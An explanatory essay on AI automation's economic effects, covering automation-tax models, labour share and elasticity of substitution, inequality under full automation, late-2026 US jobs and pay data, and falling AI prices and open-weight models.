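In an appendix, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas answer several versions of the objection that owners could replace the lost sales by spending their profits on the same products as workers do. They reply that wealthy owners save much of any extra income or spend it on luxuries, and that a company with factories and a brand for cheap clothing can't quickly start selling yachts. This is plausible, and partial spending wouldn't help much. Even if owners spent half their profits in the industry, the competitive rate in the example would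 still be 53.6 percent. But the argument is about mass-market firms, and luxury producers would be hiring as owners bought more from them.

Wages might also fall toward the cost of AI until firms saved nothing by automating, and the excess automation would end. Workers would then earn little more than the AI costs, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reasonably do not call this a solution.

Interest rates are the most serious difficulty. When income moves from workers to owners, people as a whole try to save more, and interest rates fall. Businesses then borrow more to invest and households borrow more to spend, until total spending has recovered. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that there would be no case for their tax in an economy where this works smoothly. They reply that it may not work if interest rates are already near zero and cannot fall far enough, or if people who have lost their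 jobs cannot borrow. Their model includes neither condition, and they describe this reply as an argument for the model's robustness rather than a result. A general-equilibrium version is in preparation.

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models interest rates directly and finds that automation can cause a slump, because it reduces the share of income that goes to workers, who spend more of what they get. A central bank can turn the slump into a boom by cutting interest rates. In the short run, though, AI makes it harder to keep both inflation and unemployment low. Later, weak demand may push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero.

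A central bank's tools are also imprecise. In *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, a Bank of Canada paper, Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026) study a two-sector economy in which wages do not fall easily. AI creates unemployment in this economy unless the central bank supports demand, but the bank can't aim that support at the sector that needs it.

Both papers make the fear of lost spending more credible, but they also describe a remedy that the layoff model leaves out. The case for the automation tax therefore depends on how often central banks will be unable to apply that remedy. A mistake in either direction would be expensive. If other customers replaced all the spending that displaced workers cut, firms would do best to automate 60 percent of their tasks, but a tax of 0.315 would hold them to 28.5 percent. Even if the government returned the revenue, the tax would cost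 0.05 per task in lost profits, exactly as much as having no tax when the trap is real.

### Workers who cannot borrow, and juniors who cannot learn

Firms may automate too much when the workers they replace cannot borrow while looking for new work, a problem unrelated to the firms' customers. Beraja and Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* (2025), which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider the closest work to their own, examines this problem. For example, a bookkeeper who will earn a good salary again in two years, after retraining, may have to give up her flat in the meantime because no bank will lend her money against that salary. The firm that replaced her ignores this hardship when it decides how fast to automate.

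In Beraja and Zorzi's model, even a single firm automates too much, and the reason to limit automation is to protect workers. In the layoff model, excess automation requires competition, and limiting it would be worthwhile for the sake of profits alone. This difference matters for the reply about interest rates. If the trap exists only because displaced workers can't borrow, there may be a good case for slowing automation, but competition is less clearly the cause.

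*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), a University of Chicago working paper, examines a loss that appears years later. Senior lawyers learned their judgement by reviewing contracts as juniors. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm saves money now, but the profession will have fewer experienced lawyers in future. Most of that loss falls on other firms, since lawyers take their skills with them when they change jobs. A junior lawyer could offer to work for less in return for the chance to learn, but no one person's pay cut is large enough to change what a firm automates.

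AI also helps experienced people develop new products and services, which create new tasks for juniors. When people can learn a lot on the job, the Chicago model can therefore settle into either of two lasting states. In one, firms automate little, juniors learn quickly, and there are plenty of skilled managers to create more work. Cheaper AI then makes people better off. In the other, firms automate most entry-level work, few people become skilled, and cheaper AI pushes learning towards zero. Junior wages are lower in the first state, but people starting their careers can expect to do better over their lifetimes.

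Firms earn about the same profits in both states, so they have little reason to seek the better one. This is less hopeful than the layoff trap, where firms would gain from a rule that restrained all of them.

Afrouzi and colleagues warn against a general tax on AI because it would also discourage managers from using AI to create work. They propose taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidizing the development of new tasks at the same rate. The automation tax in *The AI Layoff Trap* avoids part of the problem with a general tax because it applies only to tasks taken from people, but it gives firms no additional reason to create new tasks.

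Afrouzi and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which people randomly assigned to use AI acquired less skill. The experiment doesn't settle whether this effect could lead a whole profession into a trap. Gaur (2026), in *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths*, used a large set of résumés to estimate which jobs prepare young people for which later ones. In the resulting model, automating one occupation can lead to more automation further up the career ladder, but young people also respond by choosing different first jobs, which softens the effect on relative wages. Young people in the Chicago model can't respond this way because they stay within one occupation.

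### Is there a fixed amount of work?

Many economists and investors think such warnings repeat the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so every task a machine takes leaves less for people. Fortune (2026) reported that David George, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the AI "job apocalypse" a "complete fantasy" that rests on an error economists have been correcting for over a century. His firm invests in AI companies and would profit from wide adoption, but he is right about the fallacy.

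Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, explains how automation can increase the demand for workers. If AI halves the human work in a legal contract, and the lower price leads people to buy three times as many contracts, lawyers have 50 percent more work. If people buy only a few more, lawyers have less. Because the same technology can do either, Tadepalli thinks it makes no sense to sort AI into kinds that help workers and kinds that replace them. But he also believes that AI companies plan to automate almost all work, and if they succeed, AI would draw up the additional contracts as well.

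The layoff model avoids the simple form of the fallacy, because people who lose their jobs can find others, and the gap disappears if they recover their full wages. But it leaves out the effect that Tadepalli describes. It assumes that workers spend a fixed share of their income on the industry's products, however cheap those become, and that lower prices never lead a firm to hire more people. If customers want much more of an industry's product as its price falls, the industry could automate heavily and still need its staff.

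Much of the dispute is therefore about the size of η, the share of lost wages that people recover. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think it is well below 1, and cite research from 1993 that found large, lasting earnings losses among displaced workers. That is good evidence about those workers, but the model depends on total spending. If a dismissed clerk takes a job at half the pay while a new data centre hires an unemployed electrician, the clerk is much poorer but shops may sell as much as before. Past waves of automation often led to more and better-paid work, but only after delays that were hard on the people who lived through them. Whether that happens again depends on how quickly AI learns to do the new jobs too.

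Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a test for whether the trap exists. A technology that cuts costs should raise profits, so they would look for industries where profits fall while firms lay off many workers. The effect should be strongest where many small firms compete, and they suggest starting with customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. They say that layoffs have not yet been large or fast enough to produce a clear signal, and that they have identified a weakness in the economy rather than a current crisis. Price wars could also lower profits, so researchers would need to show that sales had fallen because customers had lost their wages.

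## What happens to wages and inequality once machines can do most work?

The layoff trap concerns firms that lose customers while displaced people look for work. Even if everyone finds a new job and spending recovers, workers may end up with a different share of what the economy produces. That share depends largely on how easily firms can replace people with capital, such as machines, buildings and software. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, written σ (sigma). If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment, firms use about 20 percent more equipment per worker when σ is 2, and about 5 percent more when σ is 0.5.

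### How σ divides income

The standard model is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, which gives output Y from capital K and labour L:

Y = A × [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A is overall productivity, and α is the weight of capital in production. If firms compete, and pay for each input what one more unit of it adds to output, then

capital income / labour income = α/(1 − α) × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

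Adding capital lowers capital's share of income when σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is below 1, which makes the two gross complements. It raises capital's share when σ is above 1, which makes them gross substitutes.

Suppose workers receive two thirds of income, so owners receive half as much as workers, and then capital per worker quadruples. With σ at 0.5 the exponent is −1, and the ratio falls from 1/2 to 1/8. Workers now get eight ninths of income, or about 89 percent. With σ at 2 the exponent is 1/2, the ratio doubles to 1, and workers get 50 percent. The same model gives the change in wages and in owners' total income:

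| σ | Labour share afterwards | Change in wages | Change in owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% | +78% | −56% |
| 1 | 67% | +59% | +59% |
| 2 | 50% | +33% | +167% |
| Perfect substitutes | 33% | 0 | +300% |

In the first row, owners have four times as much capital but earn less than half their old income. A carpenter gets little use from a fourth hammer, so owners competing to rent out hammers get almost nothing for them. Wages rise in the first three rows, even where labour's share falls, because each worker has more equipment.

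In the last row, a machine can do whatever a worker does. People can still find jobs, but they earn no more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work. Adding machines leaves wages unchanged as long as nothing else becomes scarce. If production also needs land, wages fall as machines are added. Suppose landowners always receive a fifth of income, and adding robots quadruples the combined workforce of people and machines. Output triples, but wages fall by about 24 percent, and human workers' share of income drops from 80 to 20 percent.

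Labour's share falls but wages rise in a wide range between these cases. Yango's *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) treats AI as a separate kind of capital. In its model, better AI lowers labour's share once the elasticity between labour and AI exceeds 1, but lowers wages only when the elasticity exceeds about 3, well above the usual estimates.

### Which share is best for wages?

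The average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per worker, so it can rise while the share falls. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that the labour share that maximises the average wage depends only on capital per worker, provided that firms compete and doubling all inputs doubles output. When the actual share is above that level, further automation raises the average wage while lowering labour's share.

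They estimate that labour's share was too high in this sense in all twelve rich countries they studied. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the share (from 60 to 59.4 percent, for example) raises average wages by about 2.4 percent. They calculate that labour's falling share accounts for about 16 percent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019.

These figures need caution because they depend on the units used to measure capital. With σ at 1, close to the American estimate of 0.92, wages are highest when workers' share of income is 1/ln(k), where k is capital per hour of work. If k is 200 dollars, that share is 19 percent. But if the same capital is measured in thousands of dollars, k is 0.2, and wages are highest when workers receive all the income. This happens because the calculation holds productivity fixed while the share changes, and what counts as "the same productivity"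 depends on the units. The general point that wages can rise as workers' share falls does not depend on them.

Autor and Kausik also assume that new technology or additional capital causes the fall in the labour share. If companies instead gain market power and use it to hold down pay, wages fall along with the labour share. Even in the favourable case, they expect a lower labour share to widen inequality, because few people own much capital.

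### Three kinds of worker

Average wages can rise while many people's wages fall. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) divide workers by their relation to AI. AI can replace some workers, such as translators and customer service staff. Others, such as machine learning engineers, help build AI but could also do useful work elsewhere. Still others, such as nurses and teachers, neither build AI nor compete with it.

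A translator can't earn more than the price of AI that does the same job, so translators' wages fall as AI improves. Engineers' wages rise faster than national income because AI companies and other employers compete to hire them. Nurses' wages rise in line with national income.

In Jackson and Kanik's numerical illustration, the three groups of workers are equally large and start on the same pay. The formulas imply that by the time AI has taken over all the replaceable work outside the AI industry, national income is about 10 percent higher. Nurses and teachers earn 10 percent more, engineers 65 percent more, and replaceable workers 45 percent less. The replaceable workers now work in the AI industry, training and checking the systems, and from then on their wages rise with everyone else's. If the AI industry doesn't need their labor, their wages keep falling.

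Retraining a translator as an engineer helps that person, but in this model it doesn't narrow the gap in pay. More engineers make AI cheaper to build, so the remaining translators' wages fall by the same percentage as the engineers' wages.

In the competitive version of the model, all income goes to workers, so the labour share stays at 100 percent even as pay becomes much more unequal. A steady labour share would therefore not be good evidence that AI is leaving workers unharmed.

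### Piketty's spiral

Once owners of capital receive most of the income, it matters more who they are. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discuss this using Thomas Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*. Piketty argued that rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns, so their wealth grows faster than other people's and inequality increases until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it.

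Incomes grow ever more unequal this way only if capital's share of income does not shrink as capital accumulates. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think Piketty was wrong about the past, because σ has been below 1. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not highly substitutable for labour, at least in the United States. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have lower capital shares. Inventors have also concentrated on saving labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input. When rich people accumulated capital, they raised other people's wages and lowered the return on their own wealth.

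Full automation would end this correction. Trammell and Patel use the term to mean that machines can make every good, or a close substitute, and capital is abundant. Robots then need no human operators and can build more robots, so owners can keep adding them without running short of workers. The owners' share of income approaches 100 percent, though wages might still be high in absolute terms.

In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75 as capital's share of income approached 100 percent. But about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and about half the wealth of the poorer half is in ordinary housing, which doesn't help produce robots or computer chips. Company shares are more likely to gain value, and the richest 1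 percent of households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, while the poorer half own 1 percent. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient for shares well over 0.9 and suggest that the one for income might reach 0.95. The highest income Gini coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Differences in saving could then widen the gap further. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 10 percent a year. If one reinvests 90 percent of that income and the other 50 percent, the first will be about 6.5 times as rich as the second after 50 years. Trammell and Patel expect much higher returns under full automation. At 30 percent, the first family would be about 140 times as rich.

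Rich investors can also buy into private companies, often while they are growing fastest. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. In a June 2026 debate on Patel's podcast, Trammell was fairly relaxed about this because he thought OpenAI and Anthropic would probably sell shares to the public before long.

Trammell and Patel worry more about inheritance. In the past, heirs often spent the family fortune, and other people built new ones through work and enterprise. If machines did all the work and founded the companies too, a family that spent its capital could not earn it back. Parents would have good reason to put their wealth in trusts that stop their heirs from spending it. Trammell and Patel conclude that inequality would become extreme without a heavy, progressive tax on capital, which countries would have to agree on.

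### How far could labour's share fall?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that AI will lower labour's share of income, but doubts that the share will approach zero. People add capital only if the return covers depreciation and rewards them for waiting. When σ is above 1, the return on capital falls toward a floor as capital accumulates. If that floor is lower than the return savers require, they eventually stop adding capital, and workers keep part of the income.

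For example, suppose σ is 2, capital receives a third of income, and it earns 12 percent a year before depreciation. In the CES model, the return cannot fall below 4 percent as capital accumulates. If savers require 9 percent (6 for depreciation and 3 for waiting), accumulation stops when workers still have about 56 percent of income. Now suppose AI triples what any combination of capital and labour can produce. The floor rises to 12 percent, so savers keep accumulating capital and labour's share falls toward zero.

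But fast progress also makes last year's equipment obsolete. Albrecht thinks advanced AI hardware could plausibly lose 30 percent of its value a year, which would raise the required return to 33 percent. In the example with tripled productivity, accumulation would then stop with workers at about 64 percent.

Albrecht says labour's share could also fall to zero if machines were perfect substitutes for people, however little capital there was. The CES model does not support this, because workers would still earn what equivalent machines cost. His stronger point is that a decline in labour's share need not continue to zero. He still accepts that capital's share might reach 70 or 80 percent. Because ownership is so concentrated, that would make incomes far more unequal.

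He also argues that workers would bear much of a tax on capital. If savers require a 4 percent return after tax, a 20 percent tax on returns means that investments must earn 5 percent before tax. Investors drop the projects that earn less, so workers have less equipment and their wages fall. This effect is larger when σ is high, so the tax does more harm under the same conditions that worsen inequality. An international agreement could stop owners from moving capital abroad, but they could still respond to the tax by saving less.

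This is a serious objection while most people live on wages. It weakens as labour's share of income approaches zero, since there is less wage income left to lose. The government could also use the revenue to support people whose wages had fallen. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, thinks that in an economy this rich, even a very small tax could pay for everyone to live well.

### Would people still own the machines?

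Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, but he objects to several unstated ones. The two take for granted that people will still own most of the capital, make sensible decisions about it, and live under a government that can enforce property rights and collect taxes. If the law lets AI systems own property, he expects them to end up with nearly all of it, because they would be better investors. He thinks it unwise to count on today's property rights lasting once machines are far more capable than people.

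He also doubts that inequality is bad in itself. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and a life without ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. He takes more seriously the fear that the rich will turn their wealth into political power.

His objection to the forecast is about who controls AI, which can't be determined from a model of production. If he is right, today's investors may not end up with the wealth the forecast predicts for them, but people who depend on wages would be no safer.

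### Work that people want from people

Labour could keep its value if some essential part of production still needed it. For example, if machines made every part of a medical treatment almost free except for an hour with a doctor, that hour would account for nearly the whole price. Trammell and Patel agree that labour's share of income could even rise in an economy with such bottlenecks.

New tasks could also slow the decline. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the simulated labour share settles at about 40 percent if automation creates no new work for people, and at about 60 percent if new tasks balance those machines take.

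Customers may also simply prefer a person to do the work. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects spending to move toward care, teaching, hospitality and the arts as machine-made goods get cheaper. Similarly, farming's share of American jobs fell from about 40 percent in 1900 to less than 2 percent now, because people who could afford enough food spent their extra income on other things.

Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, also ran an experiment in which people bid for art prints. They valued a human-made print 44 percent more when it was the only copy than when there were many, but an AI-generated print only 21 percent more. This is evidence that people value human work differently, but not that they would spend most of their income on it. Imas says that labour's share may well shrink, but he does not expect it to reach zero.

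Trammell worked out how such preferences could keep labour's share high. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he describes a person's satisfaction from machine-made goods, K, and human services, L, with the formula

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as human services, but each additional unit adds less than the last. Suppose L stays at 1 and prices are proportional to the satisfaction from one more unit. Human services then account for 12 percent of spending when K is 2, 52 percent when K is 5, and 99 percent when K is 10. By then, people have so many machine-made goods that they will pay almost nothing for more.

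Trammell still expects labour's share to fall in the long run, because inventors keep coming up with new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that once people had enough horses, cheese and yurts, they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, their descendants bought cars and smartphones. Human services also take up the customer's time, so someone with better machine-made entertainment at home might turn down even a free concert.

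Wages could still rise. Trammell compares people in an automated economy to Italians, who earn a small part of the world's income but are better paid than if they were the only people on Earth. As long as robots' advantage over people varies from task to task, both sides can gain from trade. But he does not rule out wages falling to zero if human services cannot compete for people's time.

### What could better data settle?

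Researchers can already study some of the facts in dispute, such as how much rich people save, how quickly AI hardware loses value and who bears existing taxes on capital. The evidence on σ is fairly good, and Albrecht agrees with Trammell and Patel that σ has been below 1. Evidence on demand is much weaker. In the debate on Patel's podcast, Imas said that economists don't know how much more people will buy as prices fall, or how much extra they would pay to have a person do a particular task. Surveys and experiments could answer both questions for existing products, but not for those that AI has yet to invent.

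How far automation will go is harder to study, because past estimates of σ come from economies in which machines needed people. Trammell and Patel cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose combined forecast was that machines would be able to do all human work just after 2100, with a 25 percent chance of this by 2058. The survey predates the advances of 2026. Albrecht largely agrees with Trammell and Patel about the past, so better historical data won't resolve their dispute. They disagree about whether returns on capital would stay high enough for long enough to make wages a negligible part of income.

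## What do the figures on jobs and pay show so far?

If companies replaced people on a large scale, unemployment would eventually rise, but it hasn't in the United States. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, with 6.9 million people out of work, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Job growth was weak, however. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that economists had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month, and that the government also cut 78,000 jobs from its earlier figures for September and October.

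Unemployment can fall while jobs disappear because the two numbers come from separate surveys, one of households and one of employers. People who give up looking for work also stop being counted as unemployed. The employer survey has a margin of error of more than 100,000 jobs, so a reported loss of 6,000 could easily have been a modest gain. Neither survey separates the effect of AI from other causes.

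### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Economists at Goldman Sachs count 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). American employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month, so companies attribute fewer than one in 300 of these job losses to AI. In June, using a model that doesn't rely on company announcements, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. Over a year, that is less than 0.1 percent of American jobs.

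Goldman estimates that construction work linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. Subtracting the 208,000 layoffs from this estimate would not give the net change in jobs, because the layoff figure counts announcements and the construction figure measures jobs against a trend. The construction work also ends when the buildings are finished.

The layoff count is weak evidence because it depends on what companies choose to say. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed staff find work, records the reasons employers give for announced cuts. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May, about 40 percent of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. A change in AI's usefulness can't explain that 97 percent drop, so the series must largely reflect the timing of big announcements and which reasons companies thought would sound good.

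A chief executive who has lost customers or hired too many people may prefer to tell investors that the company is modernising. One who fears bad publicity may replace people with AI and not mention it. Some cases fall in between. Andy Challenger, of the same firm, pointed out in April that companies are moving money from jobs to AI whether or not AI can do the work. A company that dismisses 500 people to pay for computing power has cut jobs because of AI without automating them.

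Surveying workers gives a much higher number. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, described in SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Applied to the whole workforce, that would be around 5 million people, more than 20 times Goldman's count. But 3 percent of this sample is fewer than 40 people, and dismissed workers often don't know the real reason either. In the same survey, about 9 percent said AI had helped them get a promotion or other advancement.

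Goldman found that displaced workers took about five weeks longer to find a new job, and that people aged 35 and over were hit hardest, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026). This matters for the layoff trap, which depends on how much of their lost wages people recover.

### Young people in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, updated a study they first published in August 2025. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work lends itself to AI. Software developers and customer service staff are in the most exposed group.

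They found no widespread job losses. Employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed group. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed jobs now employ 89 young people for every 110 they would employ if they had kept pace with the others, a gap of 19 percent. The same calculation gave 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

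Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Base pay changed little, although the data leave out bonuses and company shares. Using Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young people's employment fell most in occupations where users hand whole tasks to Claude, but not where they mainly work through tasks with it. We would expect this if firms were automating the work that juniors learn from, as in the Chicago model of careers.

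AI may still not be the main cause. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, who may have had other troubles, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic. Young people's job growth differs by 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, but by 9 points after adjusting for how many graduates each occupation employs. The smaller figure is a better estimate of AI's effect if something else hurt graduates. But AI is especially good at the textbook knowledge that degrees teach, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect.

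The timing of the losses also makes it hard to attribute them to AI. Exposed jobs boomed early in the pandemic, and about 13 of the 30 points they have lost since mid-2020, relative to the least exposed jobs, only reversed that boom. Frank and colleagues (2026) found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT existed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the payroll figures every month, attributes the declines before 2024 mainly to causes other than AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026) used online career profiles and job advertisements, and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to payroll data and still found a link with AI.

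The firms in the ADP sample are also larger than average. In a national Census Bureau survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was only 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, and could have been zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. The two sources show similar gaps, both above 20 points, in professional, information and financial services. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration. A large gap in office work is therefore fairly well established, but the 19 percent figure shouldn't be applied to the whole country.

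In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the national household survey for June to August 2026 to look for a rise in unemployment among recent graduates. They found no significant increase compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed.

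Both results can be true, because a graduate who hoped to be a programmer and now waits tables still counts as employed. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline, so total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2 percent. Many of them may have lost the career they wanted, which the unemployment rate doesn't measure.

### The share of income paid to workers

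According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the labour share in American business outside farming was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the previous year, output per hour rose by 2.4 percent while hourly pay, including benefits and adjusted for inflation, rose by 0.7 percent, so workers earned slightly more but received a smaller share of output.

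A broader measure from the Commerce Department is lower still. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country, in the same quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) says that 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 60 percent that people often quote, because statisticians disagree about what to include:

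- **The self-employed.** A plumber's earnings pay for both her work and her van. The Bureau assumes that her hour of work earns as much as an employee's. The Commerce figure leaves her earnings out of workers' pay but keeps them in total income. If a thousand accountants left their firms to do the same work for themselves, this measure would fall even if their earnings stayed the same.
- **Housing.** Gross domestic income includes the rent that homeowners would have to pay if they didn't own their homes. Hardly any of that goes to workers, so higher rents can lower the labour share without any change in technology. The Bureau's business measure excludes owner-occupied homes.
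- **Depreciation.** Both measures include money that only replaces worn-out equipment, which nobody can spend as income. Suppose a business produces 100, pays 53 in wages and loses 15 to depreciation. Workers get 53 percent of the gross total but 62 percent of what is left after depreciation. If wages fall to 51 and depreciation rises to 20, the gross share falls by two points while the net share rises to 64 percent.

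The last of these matters more as companies fill data centres with chips that lose value within a few years. Some of the fall in the official share could reflect money spent on replacing equipment, which doesn't make owners richer.

The long decline in the labor share also began well before modern AI. Autor and Kausik list other possible causes, including trade, weaker unions and the growing power of large companies. They found that the American labor share fell by about 0.1 percent a year from 1954 to 2019, while the average share in ten European countries and Japan rose by 0.06 percent a year from 1995 to 2021. Those countries could buy much the same machines, so technology alone is unlikely to explain the American decline. The figures for Europe and Japan end before ChatGPT's release, so we can't use them to judge whether AI has changed the trend.

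### More code, but not much more software

Programmers took up AI early, so their experience gives some idea of how fast it could displace other workers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later had to reverse didn't rise.

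In a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). A manager who went by the highest activity figure might think that 36 developers could now do the work of 100, but based on releases it would take 77.

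The likely reason is that writing code is only one step. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and find people who want it. Releases are also an imperfect measure, since one can contain far more than another. But the results suggest that jobs will disappear more slowly than demonstrations of AI's abilities imply, at least while people do the remaining steps. If AI also takes over checking and planning, the gap between activity and output could close quickly. Both studies came out before the models released this autumn.

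### Why calm totals are weak evidence about the future

Goldman's economists think large AI layoffs have been delayed, and they expect employers to keep hiring and firing few people for another year, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Joseph Briggs of Goldman found that companies have historically waited for downturns to lay off workers replaced by automation, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That makes sense, because a growing firm can avoid upsetting its staff by not replacing those who leave, while a firm in a recession has to cut jobs anyway and can use AI instead of rehiring. If the pattern holds, low unemployment now is a poor guide to job losses in the next recession.

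Only a quarter of American workplaces use AI, though more than 60 percent of those in computing and publishing do. The AI boom is also supporting employment. Annual investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, and a sharp fall in that spending would eliminate jobs even if AI replaced no workers.

Still, calm totals are some evidence. Four years after ChatGPT appeared, anyone who predicted mass unemployment by now was wrong. "Delayed" is also a convenient word for a forecaster, because another quiet year can't refute it. It helps to decide in advance which figures should change, and each of the theories in the last two sections points to a different one:

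| If this is happening | Look first at | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms automate the work juniors learn from | Hiring of young people in exposed jobs | Down, with the cause in dispute |
| AI holds down the pay of people it can replace | Freelance rates and starting pay | Young recruits' base pay shows no clear link with exposure |
| Layoffs cost competing firms their customers | Sales and profits where layoffs are heavy | No clear signal |
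| Machines replace labour across the economy | Labour share after depreciation | Gross share at a record low after a long decline |

Hiring should fall first, since leaving a post empty is easier than dismissing someone. Pay for freelancers and new recruits should fall next, because employers rarely cut the wages of existing staff. Unemployment might not rise until a recession.

Some of the people most at risk are missing from these figures. The main payroll results cover full-time employees, so they leave out freelance translators and illustrators. American statistics also leave out call-centre workers abroad whose American clients switch to AI. No official series measures how much control people have over their work, so someone who keeps the same job and salary but now follows a machine's instructions appears unaffected.

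The ages of the people affected could help show whether AI or the pandemic caused the gap. If disrupted education is the problem, the gap should close at ages 22 to 25 as people who studied normally graduate. If AI is the cause and keeps improving, the gap should last and spread to older workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab already sees faint signs of a gap among people up to 34, the oldest of whom typically finished university before the pandemic.

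## Does competition also protect people, and is monopoly the greater danger?

Figures on jobs and pay leave out what people gain from AI as customers. If AI halves the cost of drafting a contract and law firms compete for clients, much of the saving goes to the clients. Defenders of competition also point out that customers have some bargaining power over a supplier when they can go elsewhere. They worry less about a race between AI developers than about a single owner of the best AI, who could set its price and decide what others may use it for.

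### Cheaper AI, and models anyone can download

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer one matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

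The cost of reaching a given test score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66 percent a quarter, and half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge extra for a new ability only until their rivals match it. Better technology would lower costs even without rivals, but a monopolist could keep more of the savings. The exact rate is uncertain, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Cheap answers to test questions also don't guarantee cheap finished work, which a person may still need to check.

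Customers can also turn to open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and run the model on their own computers. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

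Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI puts the average delay since January at four months, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a larger gap in cybersecurity. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions, so public tests may understate the gap. Raschka could compare only released models, and developers may have better ones they haven't released.

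Even a downloadable model that is six months out of date limits what developers of closed models can charge for tasks the older model does well. It also gives people some independence. A hospital that runs a downloaded model can keep using it if the developer raises its prices, changes its rules or goes bankrupt.

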